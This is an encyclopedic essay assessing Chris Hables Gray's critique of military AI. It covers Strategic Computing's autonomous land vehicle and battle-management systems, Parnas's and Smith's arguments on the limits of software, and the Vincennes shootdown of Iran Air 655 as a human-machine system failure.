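# Chris Hables Gray's critique of military artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons

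## Postmodern war and the military demand for intelligent machines

Chris Hables Gray (born 1953) is a scholar of technology and war who has criticised the military use of artificial intelligence since the late 1980s. Gray argues that armed forces want intelligent machines for reasons that have little to do with how well the machines work. Since 1945, war between great powers has been too destructive to fight to the end, and Gray argues that military planners have turned to information technology to keep war usable. Gray calls war in this period "postmodern war" and uses "technophilia" to mean a military's faith, regardless of past results, that new technology will win wars.

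Gray earned a first degree at Stanford in 1975 and a doctorate at the University of California at Santa Cruz in 1991. Donna Haraway, the theorist of science best known for "A Cyborg Manifesto", supervised the dissertation, which the Lifeboat Foundation's profile *Professor Chris Hables Gray* lists as "Computers as Weapons and Metaphors". By 1991 Gray had published a 1988 article on Strategic Computing, a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA from 1983 to 1993 to build machine intelligence for military use, and a 1989 chapter on the "cyborg soldier". Gray had also written a study of Aegis, the US Navy's computerised air-defence system, for a 1990 conference of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, an association of computer scientists worried about the military's reliance on software. The study was published in 1996. *Postmodern War* (1997) grew out of the dissertation,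 and *Peace, War, and Computers* (2005) is its sequel. *The Cyborg Handbook* (1995), which Gray co-edited, and *Cyborg Citizen* (2001) cover the merging of people and machines more broadly. The latest book, *AI, Sacred Violence, and War* (2025), applies Gray's theory to Israel's targeting software in Gaza.

When Gray began writing, applied AI mostly meant expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. One such program, NAVEX, monitored the radar data that controllers used to track the space shuttle. Under a typical rule, if a certain kind of radar station had a bias problem, NAVEX left it out of the current round of processing unless there were no others to use. According to a 1985–86 document in the Computer History Museum's collection, NAVEX let one operator do the checking that had previously taken three.

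The military wanted expert systems above all for battle management, which means using computers to track forces, assess threats and propose or choose military actions. Latella's *Remembering Gary*, a tribute to the campaigner Gary Chapman, describes one planned system that would assess the battlefield situation and help Army and Air Force commanders decide what to do. An autonomous weapon goes further by selecting and attacking targets without further human action once someone has activated it. The Phalanx gun on American warships does this against incoming missiles when its crew sets it to automatic. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot attack until a person approves.

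### How war became unusable

Gray set out the theory most compactly in *The Crisis of InfoWar*, a 1998 essay for the Austrian arts festival Ars Electronica. The festival's theme that year was InfoWar, the then fashionable doctrine that victory would go to whoever controlled information and the machines that process it. Gray starts with the weapons. From the 1500s to 1945, states built an industrial and scientific system for waging total war, and it became so destructive that a war fought with the whole arsenal would now destroy the side that started it along with everyone else. The great powers kept preparing for war anyway. In *Postmodern War*, Gray describes them as fighting through proxies, competing economically and keeping the arms race at full speed, while keeping direct combat between themselves to a minimum.

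Gray argues that war is hard to give up because it is an old and powerful institution. He does not consider it part of human nature, as he does aggression, because most people have never fought in a war and most cultures have not been warlike. Since 1945, the United States has kept a permanent war economy that pays for a steady flow of new weapons in peacetime. Many retired generals have called war obsolete, but Gray thinks it obvious that the military itself will not do so.

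The remaining option is to look for a kind of war that a government could still fight. Gray links this search to technophilia, a craving for weapons with "science fictional powers" and for wars without the usual political damage. Publishers Weekly's 1997 review of *Postmodern War* describes the idea as an effort to manage war scientifically while limiting casualties. But Gray writes that war "cannot be managed: it is not a science".

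Gray places AI in a series of American approaches to war. Planners tried game theory, the mathematics of choice between opponents who anticipate each other, as a way to keep nuclear weapons under control. In Vietnam they tried the electronic battlefield, in which aircraft dropped sensors along supply trails and computers turned the signals into targets for bombers. A doctrine for low-intensity conflict, meaning small wars and counter-insurgency, followed. The 1980s craze for AI weapons peaked with Star Wars, Ronald Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, and InfoWar came in the 1990s. Gray finds that all of these assume war is inevitable and new information technology wins wars. Disappointment does not end the cycle and can even reinforce it. The societies that rely most on information are the easiest to disrupt. Gray would count this as a reason to abolish war, but military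 planners treat it as a reason to arm cyberspace.

By 1997 about twenty labels for the new kind of war were in circulation, including technowar, cyberwar and pure war. Gray chose "postmodern" partly because military historians already used "modern war" for the centuries before, and partly because information had become as central to war as it was to the art, economics and philosophy that other scholars called postmodern.

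Pages 169 and 170 of the book list what Gray thinks has changed. Spinuzzi (2010), in *Reading :: Postmodern War*, a mostly critical review on the blog of the writing scholar Clay Spinuzzi, counts these theses among the book's best contributions:

- "the main moral justification for war is now peace"
- "war is becoming cyborgian"
- the battlefield is now a three-dimensional "battlespace"
- "many targets may not be attacked"
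- "wars can only be won politically"

Spinuzzi thinks Gray's ideas have held up well, and cites the Predator drone as an example of cyborgian war. Gray uses "cyborg" to mean any combination of soldier and machine. In his 2003 article *Posthuman Soldiers in Postmodern War*, he counts drone operators and even the clerks who serve the computers as cyborgs. Anyone judging a military AI should therefore look at the whole human-machine system, meaning the weapon, its computer, the operators, their training and the doctrine they work under.

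The thesis about winning politically matters most to the case against military AI. If it is true, no improvement in targeting can win a war. But it is too strong as a general claim, since Sri Lanka's army destroyed the Tamil Tigers in 2009 and Azerbaijan took Nagorno-Karabakh by force in 2023. The thesis better fits wars that large powers fight far from home, such as Vietnam, the war to which the critic Fredric Jameson first applied the word "postmodern".

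### Science fiction and weapons planning

In *There Will Be War!*, Gray (1994) argues that military planners share their picture of the weapons they want with a group of pro-war science fiction writers. Both groups took it for granted that information multiplies an army's strength, that new technology gives the decisive edge, and that soldiers and machines must merge. In 1985 eight science fiction writers joined Air Force researchers, pilots and professional futurists at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base for Futurist II, a conference to plan for future war. One of the writers, Joe Haldeman, came away struck by how alike the writers and the soldiers were. But James Gunn recalled the writers steering the talk towards ways of preventing war, and Susan Shwartz objected to an experiment that put a computer chip in a dog's brain as a step towards doing the same to pilots. Military projects also influenced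 fiction, and Gray traces two anthologies, *Super-Tanks* and *Space-Fighters*, to the Army's robot vehicle and the Air Force's computer co-pilot. The article is therefore good evidence that the two groups shared a vocabulary, but weaker evidence that fiction shaped what the Pentagon bought. Gray claims that fiction helps to make the inevitability of war an unexamined assumption, not that fiction alone causes weapons to be built.

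### Motive and performance

Even if Gray is right about why militaries want AI, that does not show whether AI works. Britain wanted radar in the 1930s because it feared bombers, and radar worked. The series in the 1998 essay includes only disappointments, so it cannot show that the next technology will disappoint. It leaves out precision-guided bombs and satellite navigation, which came from the same search after 1945 and did much of what their sponsors had hoped in the Gulf War of 1991.

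Gray claims in one sentence of the essay that the US military had tried since the 1970s to apply AI to battle "with no success", but he cites no trial, system or battle there to support this. He attributes the failure to military planners and AI researchers being equally ignorant of what theorists had learned about the limits of information. That argument gives a reason to expect AI to fail, but it also needs cases to support it.

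Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, argues that commercial AI succeeds because the institutions around it are favourable, and that war may not provide such conditions. A shop's recommendation software learns from millions of purchases made under much the same rules, whereas an enemy deliberately changes its behaviour to undermine what military software has learned. This argument does not depend on why militaries want AI. If it is right, ambitious military automation will tend to disappoint sober buyers as well as technophiles. It also allows for success where a task is routine and the data are steady, which Gray's "no success" rules out.

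The theory competes with other explanations of the demand, some of them quite ordinary. A commander has reason to buy an expert system if it lets one operator do the work of three, whether or not war is in crisis. DARPA's programme plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), cites critical problems in defence and an opportunity to exploit recent advances. The agency was asking for money and had reason to say this, but it may also be true. One of Gray's own theses also suggests a practical motive. If many targets are off limits, a military has a sensible reason to want machines that can tell targets apart.

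Recent evidence on how armed forces use AI gives Gray's critique mixed support. Jacobin's *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation* (2026) reviews a book by the sociologist Anthony King, who interviewed 123 insiders in American, British and Israeli military technology. King finds much "AI fetishism", which is close to what Gray means by technophilia. But he also describes a gradual automation of how military organisations operate, which is more mundane than the dreams of the 1980s.

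Hammond's *Media, War and Postmodernity* offers a rival explanation to Gray's. It also calls contemporary war postmodern, but attributes this to the collapse of grand narratives, the large shared stories that once gave Western societies a sense of purpose. On this view, governments go to war to recover some meaning, and the technology is secondary. Hammond may explain the choice to intervene abroad better than Gray does, but it is hard to see how the loss of grand narratives would explain why militaries fund battle-management software.

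Gray's version begins with nuclear weapons making total war suicidal, so countries without them should feel less pull toward military AI. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons but has been eager for AI, fitting drones with automatic guidance because Russian jamming cuts the link to the pilot. This demand comes from the battlefield, and technophilia adds little to the explanation. The theory is more useful for explaining why governments keep paying for a technology after it has failed to deliver. Gray's best example is Star Wars, which, Gray wrote in 1994, scientists had long discredited but was still alive under a new name. Gray put its budget at tens of billions of dollars a year, about ten times too high, but Congress did keep paying for it.

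### Spinuzzi's charges of error

Spinuzzi interprets the survival of Star Wars differently, as part of a longer complaint about Gray. Spinuzzi thinks rage made Gray careless, and the review cites page numbers.

Spinuzzi reports that on page 34 Gray scoffs at the idea that Third World countries are a real threat and treats them as an excuse for larger military budgets. Spinuzzi responds by citing the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold nuclear technology abroad, and says that missile defence now has a real purpose against such threats. This matters for Gray's theory of demand because, if the threats are real, some of the spending he attributes to technophilia is ordinary defence. But in the book's first chapter Gray warns that chemical, biological and nuclear weapons have spread to dozens of states and smaller groups, and Publishers Weekly read the book as predicting their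 use in regional or terrorist conflicts.

Spinuzzi also says that Gray confuses netwar with network-centric warfare, on page 24 and elsewhere. The RAND analysts John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt introduced "netwar" in 1993 for conflict over what whole societies know and believe, and later used it for loosely linked groups such as the Zapatista rebels in Mexico. Network-centric warfare is a Pentagon doctrine for connecting sensors, commanders and weapons through a shared computer network, and the name came into common use only around 1998, after the book was published. Gray correctly credits netwar to Arquilla and Ronfeldt but treats it, like cyberwar, as a high-technology doctrine in both the book and the 1998 essay, so Spinuzzi seems right about the substance. This does little damage to the theory. Netwar should be dropped from the end of the series because it describes how people organise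 rather than a machine bought to save war.

Spinuzzi's complaint about Gray's treatment of the French sociologist Bruno Latour matters less, because it has no bearing on weapons. Latour asked scholars to count objects among the participants in events. According to Spinuzzi, Gray turns this on page 75 into a demand that nonhumans have the same rights as people, which would be a bad misreading. Spinuzzi also objects that Gray scolds AI researchers for not learning from the Bhagavad Gita, a scripture in which, the review says, the warrior Arjuna must kill for the glory of Shiva. Spinuzzi makes a mistake here too, since the god who instructs Arjuna is Krishna.

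None of the charges concerns whether a machine worked in battle, so they don't weaken the claim that military AI fails. They do give reason to be cautious about Gray's accounts of other people's ideas, and to want a second source wherever the case against a particular system depends on Gray's description of it.

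## The Strategic Computing programme and Gray's verdict on it

Strategic Computing ran for ten years, cost about $1 billion and published its targets in advance, which makes it a better test of whether military AI fails than a general history of technophilia. The fullest account is *Strategic Computing* by Roland and Shiman (2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding. The two historians interviewed the programme's managers and saw many, but not all, of the agency's files.

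DARPA published its plan, with timetables running to 1993, on 28 October 1983. It asked for about $600 million for a first phase, starting at $50 million in the first year and levelling off at $150 million a year. Robert Kahn, who headed DARPA's computing office, wanted to fund better chips, computers and AI software and see what uses emerged. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, thought generals and members of Congress would pay only for products. Cooper largely prevailed, and DARPA promised a showpiece for each service: a robot scout vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle-management system for the Navy. Alarm about Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government programme to build intelligent computers, did more than any of these projects to win over Congress.

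The arrangement had an awkward consequence. Contractors had to start building the machines while other researchers were still trying to invent the parts.

### The autonomous land vehicle

The plan called for an unmanned vehicle that could drive 50 kilometres across country at up to 60 km/h, reconnoitre a target and report back. It would plan its own route, recognise landmarks and steer round obstacles. DARPA estimated that the vision system would need to execute 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, while the computers of 1983 could execute 30 to 40 million. The hardware had to fit into 15 cubic feet and run on less than a kilowatt.

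In August 1984 DARPA gave the aerospace company Martin Marietta a $10.6 million contract to build the vehicle at a site near Denver. Martin produced a fibreglass box on eight wheels, ten feet high, with a video camera at the front. A vision program traced the edges of the road in each image and listed points along its centre. A reasoning program compared this list with earlier ones and plotted a path if the list looked reliable. Otherwise it generated a substitute from stored data. A control program then compared the path with the vehicle's actual position, measured with a gyroscopic compass and odometers, and corrected the steering.

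At the first road demonstration, in May 1985, the vehicle covered 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, about 3.5 km/h, which is slower than most people walk. It steered by sight for 870 of those metres and was allowed to drive blind for up to a quarter of the course. In November 1985 it passed a harder test, which required 10 km/h on a straight stretch, 3 km/h round a sharp curve and no blind driving. Two years later it reached 20 km/h, averaged 14 km/h and steered around plastic rubbish bins in the road at up to 8 km/h. In the summer of 1987 it also became the first autonomous vehicle to drive across open country, past gullies and rock outcrops, on a route it had selected from a digital map.

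The vehicle improved quickly but still fell far short of the plan. It had trouble with shadows, repair patches, dirt tracked onto the tarmac by other vehicles, and low autumn sun glinting off pebbles in the road surface. The University of Maryland wrote four road-following programs for it. One sometimes calculated that the road had folded back under itself, another worked only on flat ground, and a third could not handle curves. The fourth could handle curves but ran too slowly on the available computers. Carnegie Mellon University ran its own test vehicle in a Pittsburgh park, where the cameras sometimes misidentified tree trunks as roads.

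Martin was also under constant pressure to pass the next demonstration, so it chose cautious, narrow techniques. The day after the successful run of November 1987, a review panel came to Denver, and the Carnegie Mellon researcher Takeo Kanade told DARPA that the work was "too much demo-driven". The Army had shown little interest, and one officer complained that the vehicle was huge, slow and white, and would make an easy target. DARPA cancelled the vehicle in April 1988.

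### The Pilot's Associate and battle management

The Pilot's Associate was supposed to work like an extra crew member. Five expert systems would divide the work of planning the mission, watching the aircraft for faults, assessing threats, suggesting tactics and communicating with the pilot, who would talk to the Associate over cockpit noise. It had to be fast, and DARPA predicted that by 1993 an expert system would be able to simulate 100 seconds of events in 20 seconds.

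In February 1986 two teams began work on rival versions of the assistant. Lockheed-Georgia's team received $13.2 million and McDonnell Aircraft's received $8.8 million. Both companies added their own money, hoping this would help them win the contract for the next fighter. Texas Instruments built a speech recogniser with a 200-word vocabulary, which pilots tested in F-16s. Roland and Shiman credit the programme with some useful components, but it ended before anyone built the assistant that the plan described.

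Battle management went better. The Navy's part consisted of two projects. The one used at sea, the Combat Action Team, was software that assessed threats to an aircraft carrier's group of ships and recommended responses. The Navy installed it on the carrier *Carl Vinson* in early 1986, found it useful in exercises that May, and took an improved version on a six-month tour of the western Pacific. But it could not keep up with events, a serious defect in a system meant to warn of attack.

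DARPA planned five expert systems for the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii. The first, FRESH, monitored which ships were ready for service and helped assign them to tasks. By 1987 the Navy was using it routinely, and it did in ninety minutes work that took the staff about fifteen hours. Developers had set up test equipment in a room near the operations centre and fed it the same data that the headquarters received, while keeping it isolated from real operations. Officers tried each version and told the developers what was wrong with it. Much of FRESH's usefulness came from how the Navy and the programmers worked together, which supports Gray's advice to judge the whole human-machine system. However, only two of the five systems ended up giving the Navy useful planning and analysis.

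The Army joined later with AirLand Battle Management, which was meant to cut the time a corps staff needed to prepare a battle plan from three days to two hours. The future users were again closely involved. An infantry division in Washington State reviewed one of the early prototypes enthusiastically, although this did not show that the system's plans would work in a war.

### What Gray and the computer scientists objected to

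Gray published "The Strategic Computing Program at four years" in the journal *AI & Society* in 1988, the year DARPA cancelled the land vehicle. The abstract describes Strategic Computing as only a small part of military AI. It draws implications for the roles of industry and universities in developing high-technology war, for political and military policy, and for what Gray calls "subtle philosophical dilemmas", including how human beings define themselves and what war will become.

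The later history supports Gray on the universities. By the end of 1985 the programme had 92 projects at 60 institutions, about half of them in industry and the rest in universities and government laboratories. By the autumn of 1988 DARPA estimated that it had helped to produce 100 doctorates and 120 master's degrees in computer science. The strangest example is the carrier program, a naval combat system that Carnegie Mellon researchers wrote without being allowed to see its secret data. They neither had nor wanted security clearances, so they developed it with false data, and the Navy put in the real information afterwards. The Navy removed the secret information again before returning the program for more work.

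On policy, the critics had a good case that a machine built for reconnaissance would later become a weapon. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, the association for which Gray later wrote the Aegis study, had warned that the land vehicle would turn into a robot tank. It never did, but in 1986 DARPA added a "smart weapons" project to the programme, which included an unmanned aircraft that would fly deep into enemy territory and bomb a target. The critics were right about the direction of the research but overestimated its speed, since Strategic Computing did not produce a working autonomous weapon of this kind.

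The critics had a weaker case for linking the programme to Star Wars. Some thought Strategic Computing was a place to hide Star Wars money, and Gray's 1998 essay treats Star Wars as the culmination of the craze for AI weapons. Roland and Shiman found no evidence of a hidden connection. Cooper thought Star Wars would not work and helped to move it out of DARPA. When Congress cut the budget in the mid-1980s, Ronald Reagan protected Star Wars, so programmes such as Strategic Computing lost more.

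The philosophical part of Gray's article is harder to test. The references, which suggest what Gray had in mind, include Haraway's cyborg manifesto, Sherry Turkle's *The Second Self*, about how computers change people's ideas of themselves, and S. L. A. Marshall's *Men Against Fire*, about how soldiers behave in combat. They raise good questions about any machine, whether or not it works, so the answers cannot show whether the Pentagon was getting machines that worked.

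Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman had taken up that more practical question in December 1984, in an assessment for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that Gray's article cites. Ornstein was a computer engineer and a leading member of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility. The following spring, the computing magazine Computers and People (1985) carried an assessment of the plan by the same three. *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (Salisbury, 2020) quotes them as finding "ordinary naivete, unwarranted optimism, and a common if regrettable tendency to exaggerate" in the plan. Their central objection was that any computer system, however fast, may behave inappropriately in a situation its designers did not anticipate. War is full of such situations, so they opposed relying on AI for decisions that could have devastating results.

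This objection is more useful than Gray's to anyone deciding whether to buy a particular system, because it describes how the system will go wrong. The land vehicle later had much this kind of trouble with pebbles and shadows. But Ornstein, Smith and Suchman were assessing one plan, and their objection is weaker when a system proves reliable. Gray asked what happens to universities, policy and soldiers when a military organises itself around such machines. That question is still worth asking if the machines work.

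Some of the doubters were inside the defence establishment. Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's System/360 computers, sat on a Pentagon advisory panel that broadly endorsed the programme in 1984. He dissented, partly because he feared the programme would waste a generation of young scientists on problems that were not ready to be solved.

### Was there "no success"?

There is good support for Gray's 1998 remark that the military had applied AI to battle "with no success", if it meant that the military did not get what DARPA had promised. Two of the three original showpieces ended early. Teknowledge and IntelliCorp failed to produce the general-purpose expert system that all three were supposed to use, so the contractors had to write narrower software. Salisbury calls the programme's record on its AI goals mixed at best and notes that DARPA stopped mentioning the programme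 in its annual reports and testimony to Congress after 1988.

"No success" is still too strong. The Navy used FRESH because it saved time. Speech recognition and natural-language software met or exceeded the goals of the 1983 plan, and both later found military and commercial use. By the end, the speech program could recognise 10,000 words of continuous speech from any speaker, in moderate noise.

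The best counter-example is DART, a planning tool from the later years of the programme. It scheduled the movement of troops, vehicles and cargo for the 1991 Gulf War, tens of thousands of items that had to reach the right place in the right order. The review *ARPA and SCI* repeats a claim by Victor Reis, DARPA's director during the war, that DART repaid thirty years of the agency's AI spending within a few months. Roland and Shiman report a more modest claim, that DART justified just the AI spending of Strategic Computing. Neither claim comes with supporting figures, and Reis had an obvious interest in the larger one. I would not put much weight on the sums, but even a small fraction of either would count as a success.

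Gray could reply that moving cargo and deciding which ship is ready to sail are not battle. Read that narrowly, the statement is nearly correct, but cruise missiles are hard to reconcile with it. Roland and Shiman count terrain-matching guidance, in which a missile finds its way by comparing the ground below with a stored map, among the early products of computer vision research. American ships fired missiles with this kind of guidance at Iraq in 1991, seven years before Gray's essay.

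Whether that counts depends on what one calls AI, and researchers in the field have been inconsistent about this. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, worked on ZOG, a shipboard information system from which the carrier program later grew. When a colleague asked him how much AI was in it, he said "none". If software stops counting as AI once it is useful, military AI will always have a record of failure that means very little.

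John Alic, reviewing the history for Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* in 2003, thought it misleading to call the programme a failure, because it mixed research with development and had no single measure of success. That seems too generous, because the plan set speeds, distances and dates for the land vehicle, and the vehicle missed them.

### Failure at the time and impossibility

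Gray's essay lists some limits of information that, in Gray's view, traditional AI had ignored. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that there are problems no computer can solve. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson argued that a part of a system cannot fully understand the whole.

The record of the land vehicle shows little or no evidence of this. Gödel's theorem does not stop a computer from telling a road from a tree trunk. The vehicle had too little computing power and no good method for interpreting images, and neither is a permanent limit. The programme's troubles have at least two other explanations. Roland and Shiman blame a failure of "connection", meaning nobody could fit together parts that did not yet exist. *ARPA and SCI* argues that they overstate the importance of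 the managers, and that the technology was not ready.

The second explanation fits the vehicle better, though not fully. Computers did become fast enough, but the expert systems of the 1980s still did not scale up to the jobs DARPA had in mind. After 1988, Carnegie Mellon continued with a series of vehicles called Navlab. The second used a different method, neural networks, which learn from examples and which Strategic Computing had discounted. It reached 62 miles an hour on the highway. Gray was therefore right to be suspicious of the traditional approach, though its problem was more ordinary than the essay suggests.

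DARPA returned to the problem with a series of races. In March 2004 it offered $1 million to any team whose vehicle could drive itself across about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert. None finished, and the best, from Carnegie Mellon, got a little over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford's entry won in just under seven hours. It covered more than four times the distance in the 1983 plan, but its average speed was about half the plan's top speed. In November 2007 Carnegie Mellon won a race through a mock town, where vehicles had to obey traffic rules and deal with other cars. Six vehicles finished. Google hired engineers from the leading teams and in 2009 started the project that became Waymo.

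Waymo now carries paying passengers in driverless cars in several American cities, and the company's own safety studies have found that its cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. It would have been wrong to conclude in 1988 that computers could not learn to drive.

The cars have also made mistakes that a human driver would probably have avoided. In May 2021 a Waymo taxi in Chandler, Arizona, came to a row of traffic cones at roadworks, stopped and blocked the road. It drove off when the company's roadside crew arrived to fetch it.

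Waymo's record is encouraging for the nearest military equivalent to a taxi, a supply truck on a known road well behind the front. It isn't evidence about a scout vehicle, which has a much harder job. Waymo has detailed maps of the streets it uses, most other drivers want to avoid a collision, and a car in difficulty can usually stop and get help from a remote worker. For a scout, the bridge on the map may be gone, jamming may have cut the radio link, and stopping may get the vehicle destroyed. The cones in Chandler caused the taxi trouble by accident, but an enemy would set up such obstacles on purpose and keep changing them once the vehicles had learned to handle them.

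Crash studies also measure only how well a car avoids hitting people. They do not show whether the same car could tell an enemy soldier from a farmer by the road.

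## Machine judgment and the human in the loop

Gray has two easily confused arguments against trusting machines with such decisions. The first is about the limits of information, since nobody can build a perfect computer or fully predict a war. The second, which is much better, is that weapons are systems in which computers, operators, training and orders fail together.

### What the theorems rule out

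In the 1998 essay, Gray argues from the work of Gödel, Church and Turing that "the perfect computer is impossible". Gödel's theorem covers only consistent systems that are strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list. Gray wrongly extends it to "any formal information system". Some simpler systems, including one that deals only with adding whole numbers, can prove or disprove every statement they can express. Turing showed that no single program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. It follows that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it does what its designers wanted.

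These results concern whether a machine can get every case right. A machine can still get a particular case right, or be right more often than a person. A chess program can beat a grandmaster even though neither can solve Turing's problem.

Gray also draws on complexity theory, in which small events can have enormous effects through feedback, so that nobody can control or even predict most complex systems. This argument applies better to wars than to weapons. Weather forecasters face the same difficulty and cannot say whether it will rain on a given afternoon next month, but they can predict tomorrow's weather well. Similarly, it is easier for a computer to predict where a missile will be in ten seconds than how a war will go over five years.

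Gray applies Bateson's point that a part cannot fully understand the whole to people as well as machines. The argument counts against the military hope, which Gray describes in *War and Information Technology*, that computers might lift the "fog" of war and bring almost painless victories, but it gives no reason to prefer a human general.

### Parnas and Smith on battle software

Gray credits Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility with explaining the limits of computer models during the first Star Wars debates. Two papers from 1985 make a practical case that does not rely on Gödel.

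David Parnas was a software engineer who had worked on programs for military aircraft for more than eight years and had not previously objected to defence research. In June 1985 he resigned from the Pentagon's panel on battle-management software for Star Wars and submitted eight essays explaining why. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) argues that software behaves differently from most other engineered products. A slightly heavier load on a bridge has a slightly larger effect, but a tiny change in a program's input can send it down a completely different path, and there are too many paths to test. Programmers therefore make software reliable by using it and correcting it. Parnas mentions programmers flown by helicopter to Navy ships, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that held computers in Vietnam. Star Wars software could not have been corrected through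 use in this way, because its first realistic test would have been a nuclear war.

Parnas also thought nobody could write a trustworthy specification for it, because fire-control software depends on assumptions about the enemy's weapons and decoys, which the enemy could change on the day of an attack. He trusted expert systems even less than ordinary programs, since their developers add a new rule whenever the old ones fail and end up with a program whose behaviour they cannot predict. Most military AI now learns from data instead, but Lindsay points out that developers have little experience to train it on because war is rare and unpredictable.

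Brian Smith, one of the three scientists who had criticised the Strategic Computing plan, wrote about the gap between a specification and the world in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). The paper begins with a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland indicated a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals. The people assessing the threat doubted the warning, partly because Khrushchev was in New York.

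Smith argues that a computer acts on a model, which necessarily leaves out most of the world. When computer scientists prove a program correct, they prove that it agrees with its specification, and they write both in terms of the same model. If nobody thought to include the moon, the program can be proved correct and still raise a false alarm. Simulations have the same limitation. Undark describes a 2020 contest, sponsored by DARPA, in which an AI pilot beat a human in five simulated dogfights. The result is good evidence that a machine can do one hard task better than a person, but not that it could handle whatever the simulator left out.

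John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, was unimpressed by this sort of criticism. In his notes *Computing for SDI* (1985), he replied to Parnas and the computer professionals that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex programs. In a letter that July, McCarthy (1985) accused critics of speaking beyond their competence to help the campaign against Star Wars, an accusation that fits Parnas badly. McCarthy was right that no law rules out verification, since Turing's result does not prevent anyone from proving a particular program correct. But such a proof requires a specification to check the program against, and McCarthy's argument does not supply one.

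In 1985 computer scientists could prove a program correct only if it was no longer than a few hundred lines. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines, does what its specification requires.

Smith's objection still applies despite this progress. The core of an operating system deals mostly with things its designers have defined themselves, such as memory and running programs, so they can specify quite exactly what it should do. Nobody can describe a hostile aircraft as exactly, so a proof about a targeting program would not settle whether the program's description of one is right.

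The 1991 Gulf War produced a case close to what Parnas and Smith had in mind. A Patriot missile battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to stop an Iraqi Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) explains that the Patriot's tracking lost precision when its computer ran for a long time. Specialists knew this and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect soldiers to run the computer that long without restarting it.

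Parnas's point about testing is weaker for weapons that fight often. Ukrainian developers can see how a drone's guidance performed in last week's fighting and change it, which nobody could have done with Star Wars.

### The shooting down of Iran Air 655

Gray's other argument concerns how the whole human-machine system behaves. Gray holds that when a system fails because of "so-called human-error", the whole system has still failed, including its computers. The main example is the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser with the Aegis air-defence system. On 3 July 1988, it shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board.

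The *Vincennes* was already in a fight. *The Fog of War*, a Navy historian's account (Cox, 2018), describes how Iranian patrol boats fired a machine-gun burst ahead of the cruiser's helicopter. Captain Will Rogers went after them at full speed and crossed into Iranian waters, against standing orders. The cruiser opened fire at 9.43. Four minutes later the airliner took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that the Iranian air force also used.

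An operator on the *Vincennes* picked up a military identification signal, probably from an F-14 fighter on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and attributed it to the airliner. A sailor checked the timetable in the dim control room but missed the flight, partly because of its delay and a change of time zone. Then the forward gun jammed, and Rogers ordered a hard turn to bring the other gun to bear, which sent loose equipment flying. The crew sent ten radio warnings and got no answer, but none were on the air traffic control frequencies the pilot was using. One officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this. He had held fire at 20 miles, but at about 10 miles he launched two missiles.

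The Navy recovered the ship's data tapes. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares them minute by minute with what the crew remembered and reported.

| Around the time of firing | Aegis tapes | Crew's reports and recollections |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | about 12,950 feet | about 7,800 feet, in several accounts |
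| Movement | climbing | descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | about 445 knots |
| Identification signal | the airliner's civilian code only | a military code linked to Iranian F-14s |

The mistakes continued well after the fight. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* shows that Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first told the public that the plane was diving and outside its air corridor, when it was actually climbing and inside the corridor.

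The investigators concluded that Aegis "functioned as designed" and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. They attributed the false reports of a descent mainly to stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack disregard evidence that does not fit. Time reported the leaked findings under the title *Blaming Men Not Machines*.

The computer may have contributed to the error. Aegis first labelled the airliner track 4474, then changed it to 4131 to match the number that another American ship, the USS *Sides*, was using. According to Cox, it reassigned 4474 to a distant Navy jet that was descending towards a carrier, so when Rogers asked about 4474, he got correct information about the jet instead of the airliner. This reconstruction comes from a 1992 thesis by the naval officer Kristen Dotterway, and Ding treats it as possible but not established.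 An entry in the inquiry's timeline is consistent with it. About two minutes before the launch, an operator briefly called up track 4474 and got an aircraft 110 miles away at 448 knots, almost exactly the speed the crew reported for the airliner. However, that aircraft was at 11,900 feet, so the entry does not by itself explain the figure of 7,800.

If the reconstruction is right, Aegis worked as its designers intended and still contributed to the deaths of 290 people. The case illustrates the gap Smith describes between a system's specification and the world, and it shows that the gap can exist in a weapon with a person in charge.

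### Gray's list and Nugent's reply

Gray lists causes ranging from the ship's guns to American foreign policy, and refers readers to the Aegis study, "AI at War", for the documentation. Gray starts with technical faults, including the jammed gun, unreliable Phalanx guns, missiles that need miles to accelerate and a badly designed display. The crew had trained only for fleet battles with the Soviet Union. Other ships had identified the airliner correctly, but the *Vincennes* was in charge because it had the best computer. Gray then blames scenario fulfilment, the doctrine behind the training and command arrangements, the tactic of entering Iranian waters, a strategy of provoking Iran, and American support for Iraq. Gray also says there is evidence that tests on the Phalanx's circuit cards were faked. On this account, Rogers fired early because he could not trust his last line of defence.

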